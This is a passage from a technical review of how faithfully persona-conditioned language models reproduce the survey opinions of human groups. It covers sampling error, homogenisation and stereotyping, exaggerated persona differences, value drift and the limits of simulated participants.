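Asking for a prediction about someone else worked best for three of the four models. Low scores in the column for the user's country aren't necessarily a fault, because telling an assistant where you live isn't asking for the opinions of people in your country. The gains were also small compared with how much the answers changed. With the third-person version, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 on average but ended up only 0.073 closer to the survey.

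The test has two weaknesses. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79 percent of the third-person questions and 86 percent of the persona questions, so its two scores cover different sets of questions. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared a single answer per prompt with a whole country's distribution. If a country splits 60 to 40, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from that distribution. The results therefore show which wording helps a model find a typical answer, but not which wording reproduces the disagreement within a country.

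### Sampling error in the human data

Even a model that exactly matched a group's true opinions would get an imperfect score, because the survey only estimates them. If 20 members of an evenly split group answer a yes-or-no question, such a model's prediction will differ from the survey result by about nine percentage points on average.

Sampling error affects comparisons between groups even more. If two groups have identical, evenly split opinions, samples of 20 people from each will differ by about 13 points on average. Some of the groups in da Silva and colleagues' data have samples that small. The survey therefore overstates how much such groups differ, so a model that predicted the true differences would appear to flatten them. The random part of the survey's pattern also limits how high the structure score can go.

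This may help explain why adaptability depends on the elicitation method. In one version of the test, Da Silva and colleagues sampled one model answer per respondent, which gives the model's figures sampling error much like the survey's. In the other, they averaged token probabilities, which have no sampling error. For the smallest model as released, a two-billion-weight version of Qwen, sampled answers gave a higher ratio on all four questions, such as 0.42 compared with 0.19 on political ideology. An evaluator should therefore compare two models' flattening only when both were tested with the same method.

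Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the missing structure. GPT-5.6 Terra's overall score of 0.73 on religious attendance requires a structure score of at least 0.38, so the survey contains a pattern that a model can recover, at least on that question. A more direct check would be to calculate the structure score of a second sample of real people from the same groups.

Suh and colleagues checked accuracy in this way by resampling real respondents. On OpinionQA, their best model covered (0.178 − 0.094)/(0.178 − 0.031), or 57 percent, of the distance between equal probabilities and a fresh sample of people. This percentage is easier to interpret than the model's distance of 0.094 alone.

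A survey's wording, translation or timing can also introduce errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Wu and Bodhwani suggest repeating an analysis with other reasonable weights or groupings, especially when the difference between two models is smaller than the uncertainty in the human figures.

### New questions, new groups and old data

A model can also do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Testing it on questions left out of training shows whether it can predict answers to new questions, and testing it on groups left out of training shows whether it can predict the answers of new groups. A model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

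Overlap between training and test questions is easy to miss when datasets come from related surveys. When da Silva and colleagues trained a small model on the SubPOP data, its overall score improved in only two of eight tests. Both tests were on religious attendance, the test topic with the most similar questions in the training data.

Published results can also enter a model's pretraining text. *Survey Response Generation* dealt with this by adding survey data on votes in the 2025 German election to its tests, because the Llama and OLMo models it used came out before that survey. Data newer than the model is the safest choice, although opinions may have changed since the model's training text was written.

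### Rare answers and reasons

The distance can be small even when the model misses an answer, so evaluators should also count the answers that people gave and the model didn't. They need enough samples to do this. If a model gives an answer 5 percent of the time, there is a 21 percent chance that it won't appear in 30 samples, but less than a 1 percent chance that it won't appear in 100. The survey can also miss rare answers. A view held by one person in a hundred will be missing from most groups of 20 respondents, so an evaluator can't assume the model invented a view just because the survey didn't record it.

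Even a model that gives each answer as often as people do may combine the answers in unrealistic ways. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compared how answers to different questions go together and found that models gave typical combinations of opinions, while real people's combinations were less predictable, especially on social and political topics. Scoring each question separately therefore overestimated how well the models matched people.

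A component can also match a group's answers without matching its reasons. Suppose 60 percent of a neighbourhood opposes closing a street to cars, mostly because disabled residents need access. A component might predict the 60 percent correctly but attribute the opposition to a fear of losing trade. This error might not matter to a pollster, but it matters in a system such as Modular Pluralism, which builds its replies from the components' comments. Survey percentages can't reveal it. Wu and Bodhwani say that claims about a group's reasons need evidence about those reasons, such as explanations collected from its members.

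### Reading a claim of fidelity

These questions help in judging a claim that a model represents a group:

- Whose answers define success, and how many people are in the smallest group?
- Are there results for each group, or only for the total?
- Does the model do better than giving every group the population's average answer, and how close does it come to a second sample of real people?
- Did conditioning bring the model closer to the group, or only change its answers?
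- Are the differences between groups the right size, between the right groups and in the right direction?
- Did the evaluator obtain answers in the same way that the finished system will?
- Could the model have seen the questions, the respondents or the published results during training?
- Which answers that people gave are missing?
- If the claim covers reasons, did anyone ask members of the group for theirs?

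## Where do conditioned models misrepresent the groups they portray?

A model told which group to answer for can come closer to the group's typical answer and still misrepresent the people in it. Recent tests have found that simulated members of a group are too alike, opposite personas are too far apart, disagreements appear between the wrong groups, and some personas never express the values assigned to them. Combining many components removes only some of these errors.

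### Members who answer too much alike

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, using the profiles of 1,000 respondents. Each model answered once with no information about the user and once with a profile of the user's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The paper measured agreement as the correlation between a person's answers and the model's, averaged over people.

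They also calculated a homogenisation rate, which is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer than the person's own answers to the median answers of the person's group. The rate would be about 50 percent if the model gave the answers of another randomly chosen member of the group.

The last two columns of the table are ratios of the model's figure to the human one, so 1 is correct.

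| Model | Agreement, no profile | Agreement, profile | Homogenisation, percent | Spread within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
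| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Profiles raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.27 for five of the seven models. In all five, the pull towards the centre was stronger for the real groups than for groups with randomly shuffled labels. Four of the seven models made people within a group too similar and the groups too different from each other.

A high homogenisation rate can be reasonable. If a model is given only six facts about a person, the group's typical answer is a sensible guess, and a model that always gave that answer would have a homogenisation rate close to 100 percent. Treating the guesses as a population is misleading, however, because a thousand best guesses vary much less than a thousand people's answers. The exaggerated distance between groups is better evidence of stereotyping, since guessing well doesn't require overstating that distance.

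Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66 to 44 percent, but agreement also fell for five of the seven models. GPT-5 had written the user's side of each conversation from the same kind of profile, so the conversations contained no new evidence about that person's values. With 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models again moved away from the group's centre, but the test didn't check whether they moved towards the person.

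### Opposite personas pushed too far apart

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas built from 26 characteristics. Each persona was low, neutral or high in each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The models then filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, and Xiao and colleagues compared their answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

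The table's first column of figures is the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the questionnaire score. The gap is the difference in scores between high and low personas, measured in standard deviations within those groups. Coverage is the share of real respondents with at least one simulated persona close to them.

| Model | Follows assigned trait | Gap, high to low | Coverage |
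|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| The same, fine-tuned on characters | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| The same, fine-tuned on personas | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a gap of more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where a gap of two counts as "huge". That benchmark is too strict because the personas were assigned high or low levels of the trait being measured. If we sorted real people by a normally distributed trait and compared the top and bottom thirds, the gap would be about 4.1. The two models with gaps near four are therefore plausible on this measure, but gaps of 8 to 14 are far too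 large.

Following the persona less closely didn't solve the problem. MiniMax-M2-Her had a small gap, but its answers mostly fell outside the range of real people's answers. Fine-tuning on personas reduced coverage in both model families, and the fine-tuned Llama model gave the middle answer 84 percent of the time.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage rose slowly and stayed well below the human level. Some of the shortfall may come from the personas, which were deliberately varied rather than sampled to match Americans. But Qwen3 32B's answers still formed separate clusters when it was given the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents, whose own answers were spread evenly.

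The direction of the error depends on the task. On 131 moral dilemmas, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers. A model can therefore exaggerate personality and almost ignore politics, so a developer can't correct both errors by shrinking every difference by the same amount.

### Disagreement between the wrong groups

Da Silva and colleagues tested Population Fidelity and found that the largest simulated differences were often between the wrong groups. Two other studies have tested this in different ways.

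In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education, income and politics. They measured how far apart pairs of groups were in human data, selected pairs that disagreed strongly, and had models answer as both groups in each pair. They then correlated the human and simulated distances, much as the structure measure in Population Fidelity does. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 on OpinionQA, from −0.30 to 0.09 on trolley-style moral dilemmas, and from −0.37 to 0.10 on ratings of how attractive websites look.

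These correlations probably understate how well the models capture differences between groups. Selecting only pairs that disagree strongly leaves little variation to predict. Groups defined by four attributes can also be very small, and choosing the largest observed differences favours pairs whose differences are partly due to chance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report how closely a second sample of people would have reproduced these differences.

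In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models with seven to nine billion weights got the direction of group differences right on American survey questions, such as whether older or younger people are more in favour. The models were right 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time, so sampling error explains little of the models' shortfall.

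Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from before and after assistant training. In six of eight comparisons, the version whose answers changed more with the persona was further from the distributions of human answers. Most of this gap came from overconfidence, and fitting one temperature per version to human answers almost removed the extra error from choosing the more responsive version. But changing the temperature can't correct the direction of a difference between groups. If a model wrongly predicts that older people are more in favour than younger people, making both predictions less certain doesn't change their order.

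### Several attributes at once

Real people have many attributes, so a persona usually combines several. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) studied how Nepalis discuss emigration. It defined six personas by their stance on migration, main motive, value orientation (towards self, family or nation) and emotional tone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash each answered six questions as each persona, producing 108 replies. Three native speakers labelled the replies without knowing the assigned persona.

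The labels matched the intended stance in 59.3 percent of replies, the motive in 75.0 percent, the value orientation in 69.4 percent and the tone in 76.9 percent. All four matched in only 33.3 percent of replies.

Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that models can adopt single attributes but rarely whole personas. Errors on the single attributes may be enough to explain this. If those errors were independent, all four attributes would match in 0.593 × 0.750 × 0.694 × 0.769, or about 24 percent, of replies. The models did better than that, so the study gives no evidence that combining attributes causes extra errors. Even a model that was right 90 percent of the time on each attribute would get all four right in only 66 percent of replies.

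Some of the misses may also come from differences in interpretation. When the same speakers labelled real comments that expressed a persona, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study found no difference between personas with individualist values, which are closer to Western norms, and those with collectivist Nepali values. With so few replies, it could have missed a gap of nearly 20 points.

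Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence that attributes interfere with one another. They measured how much a single trait statement changed a model's answers, then put the same statement inside a long personal profile. In models without assistant training, the statement then had only 2 to 10 percent of its original effect. The test doesn't show whether the other traits or the length of the text caused the drop.

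Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the distance between personas in the models' activations. In a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9 as they added education, decision style and background to personas that gave only age and gender. These distances don't measure how much the personas' answers differ, but richer personas also did worse in a practical test. When predicting whether marketing emails would get many clicks, personas with only age and gender were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for detailed customer profiles.

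On OpinionQA, combining education with gender worked well for one model, but combining politics with income often made the match with human answers worse. This is a problem for political surveys because party and ideology are among the best predictors of people's answers. A developer who models narrow demographic groups should therefore check the combinations the system will use, even if each attribute works on its own.

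### Values that a persona never expresses

In a conversation, a persona has to express its values without being asked a survey question. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey respondents in eight cultural regions. Each persona had a position on the two contrasts that Zhang and colleagues used: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression. The personas held 3,895 conversations about 15 subjects, such as remote work and the retirement age, and kept a summary of earlier conversations as memory.

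Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each persona expressed. The table shows the percentage of personas that expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations and the percentage that later drifted. Both columns use the strict scoring, which doesn't count a balanced position as a match for a persona assigned to one end of a scale.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
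|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1 | 6.4 |

Low drift is weak evidence of fidelity because a persona can consistently express the wrong values. Personas told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing, perhaps because the instruction steered the models toward winning the argument.

When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and gave only the values, the success rate rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. This suggests that the models inferred values from nationality or class, and that these overrode the stated values. But the second test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over the combinations of values. Personas near the middle of either scale were the hardest to portray, so the different sample could explain part of the improvement.

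All three models also shifted the population towards traditional and survival values. Personas with these values made up 10 percent at the start. By the end, the judge placed 18 percent of GPT-4o's personas, 37 percent of Gemini's and 39 percent of Gemma's in that category. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite tendency, towards secular and self-expressive values, in models without personas. The discussion topics may be partly responsible, because a conversation about unemployment benefits or farm prices is likely to emphasise economic security whatever the speaker's values. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate because judging values from a conversation is subjective.

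### New models and new wording

Zhou and colleagues tested whether developers can measure how a model responds to each attribute and reuse those measurements after changing the model or prompt. They used 57 attributes and seven pairs of models, each with one version from before assistant training and one from after.

Zhou and colleagues defined a persona effect as the change in the log odds of answer A over answer B when one attribute changes. If the effect is x before training and y after it, the simplest prediction is y = g · x, with the same multiplier g for every attribute. A more detailed prediction uses a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and question type. They fitted both on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

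The detailed version predicted better in six of the seven pairs, though the improvement was clear in only two. The improvement was largest for OLMo-3, where the detailed version reduced the prediction error by an extra 3.1 percent of the effects' total squared size.

The detailed multipliers were much less useful when borrowed from another model. Even after their overall size was adjusted, they did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model in 40 of 42 transfers, 29 of them by more than chance would explain. Adjusting both their average and the differences between attributes removed the clear losses but produced no clear gain.

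Changing the wording of the prompt caused similar problems. Fitting new multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old multipliers were still useful in four of the six.

These tests measure how the models react, which may not match how people react. They used small open models and questions with two answers, so larger assistants may behave differently. The results still give developers a reason to repeat group-level tests after replacing the model behind a set of personas, even if the persona descriptions stay the same.

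### How errors carry into a mixture

Suppose a system has the correct mixture weights, and component g overstates the share of its group that says yes by e_g. The error in the total is

E = Σ_g w_g · e_g

We can divide each component's error into a part b that all components share and a part u_g specific to that component. Because the weights sum to one,

E = b + Σ_g w_g · u_g

If the specific errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, the second term has a typical size of σ · √(Σ w_g²). With G equally weighted components, this is σ/√G.

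Suppose all components share an error of 6 points, and each also has its own error, typically 10 points. A single component will be off by about 12 points, a mixture of 25 components by about 6.3, and a mixture of 100 by about 6.1. Averaging is less effective when the weights are unequal. If one group has half the weight, its own error contributes about 5 points, however finely the designer divides the rest of the population.

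A mixture can therefore average out random errors, such as those caused by an odd phrase in one persona's description or by chance in a single sampled answer, but it keeps any error its components share. One example is the shift towards survival values in Atif and colleagues' conversations. This shift appeared in three models from two companies, so using a different model for each component might not remove it.

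Failing to express assigned values is also a shared error if the personas that fail all fall back on the same answer. For example, suppose two groups of equal size say yes at rates of 80 and 20 percent, and the model says yes 30 percent of the time by default. If 40 percent of the personas answer as their group would and the rest give the default, the components predict 50 and 26 percent. However many personas each group has, the predicted total is 38 percent instead of 50, and the gap between the groups is 24 points instead of 60.

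Other errors, such as the swapped answers in the earlier example, misrepresent the groups without changing the result for the whole population. The two faults in Zhong and colleagues' table can also combine in this way. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages of 4.5 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 2. The population's variance is 4 within the groups plus 1 between them, or 5. A model that doubles the gap between the groups, with averages of 3.5 and 7.5, and halves the standard deviation within each has a variance of 1 + 4, which is also 5. Its overall average is correct too.

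The two faults usually won't cancel so completely. With DeepSeek-V3's ratios of 0.57 and 1.40, the total variance in this example would be about 3.3, so testing it would reveal a problem. Calibration like that of Abels and colleagues could correct the total but would leave the groups 40 percent too far apart.

As with the swapped groups, errors that cancel out in the total still matter when a system answers from one requested perspective. When a system summarizes comments from several components, one comment can add a reasonable view that another left out, but a stereotype in any of them can also end up in the reply.

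### Replacing people with simulations

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that some of these errors cause harm by portraying a group as outsiders see it. Text on the internet rarely states its author's identity, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, an outsider may well have written it. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

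To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people covering 16 American identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group, and the researchers used six measures to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

When models were asked what it is like to have a given identity, the replies they wrote as a person with impaired vision were clearly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own replies in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. In a reply about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models showed no such tendency on narrower tasks, such as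 judging whether a message was toxic.

The models' replies were also less varied than people's on almost every measure. As GPT-4's temperature was raised, its replies turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Replacing identity labels with names common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the replies for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, but differences remained.

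Wang and colleagues connect these results to a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised people, such as research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to simulate blindness. They add that even more accurate models would exclude the participants they replace from decisions about how others describe them. The models they tested date from 2023. Their explanation applies to training on text without known authors, and they make no claim about models trained on data that links answers to identities, as SubPOP does for groups.

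Wang and colleagues accept that simulations may be justified in pilot studies, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend much the same limited role, in which missing an interesting possibility can be worse than following a false lead, but they are more optimistic about the future. They cite a study in which a model given long interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted their survey answers 85 percent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. The interviews also reduced the largest differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But that approach requires interviewing each person for one to two hours, so it supports Wang and colleagues' point about participation as much as it addresses their point about accuracy.

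*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, 2026) argues that better prompts and fine-tuning aren't enough for studies meant to confirm a claim, because they offer no statistical guarantee. The alternative is to collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation. The paper discusses effects measured in experiments, but a survey percentage illustrates the idea. Suppose 62 percent of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. In a random sample of 400 real people, 50 percent support it, but the model had predicted 58 percent for those same people. Subtracting the model's eight-point error from 62 percent gives an estimate of 54 percent.

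The correction works on average even if the model is badly biased, but it improves precision only if the model's predictions follow people's actual answers closely enough. It also applies only to the population that the human sample represents. If 4 of the 400 respondents are blind, a researcher can learn almost nothing from the eight-point correction about the model's error for blind people, and would have to recruit more of them to report their views.
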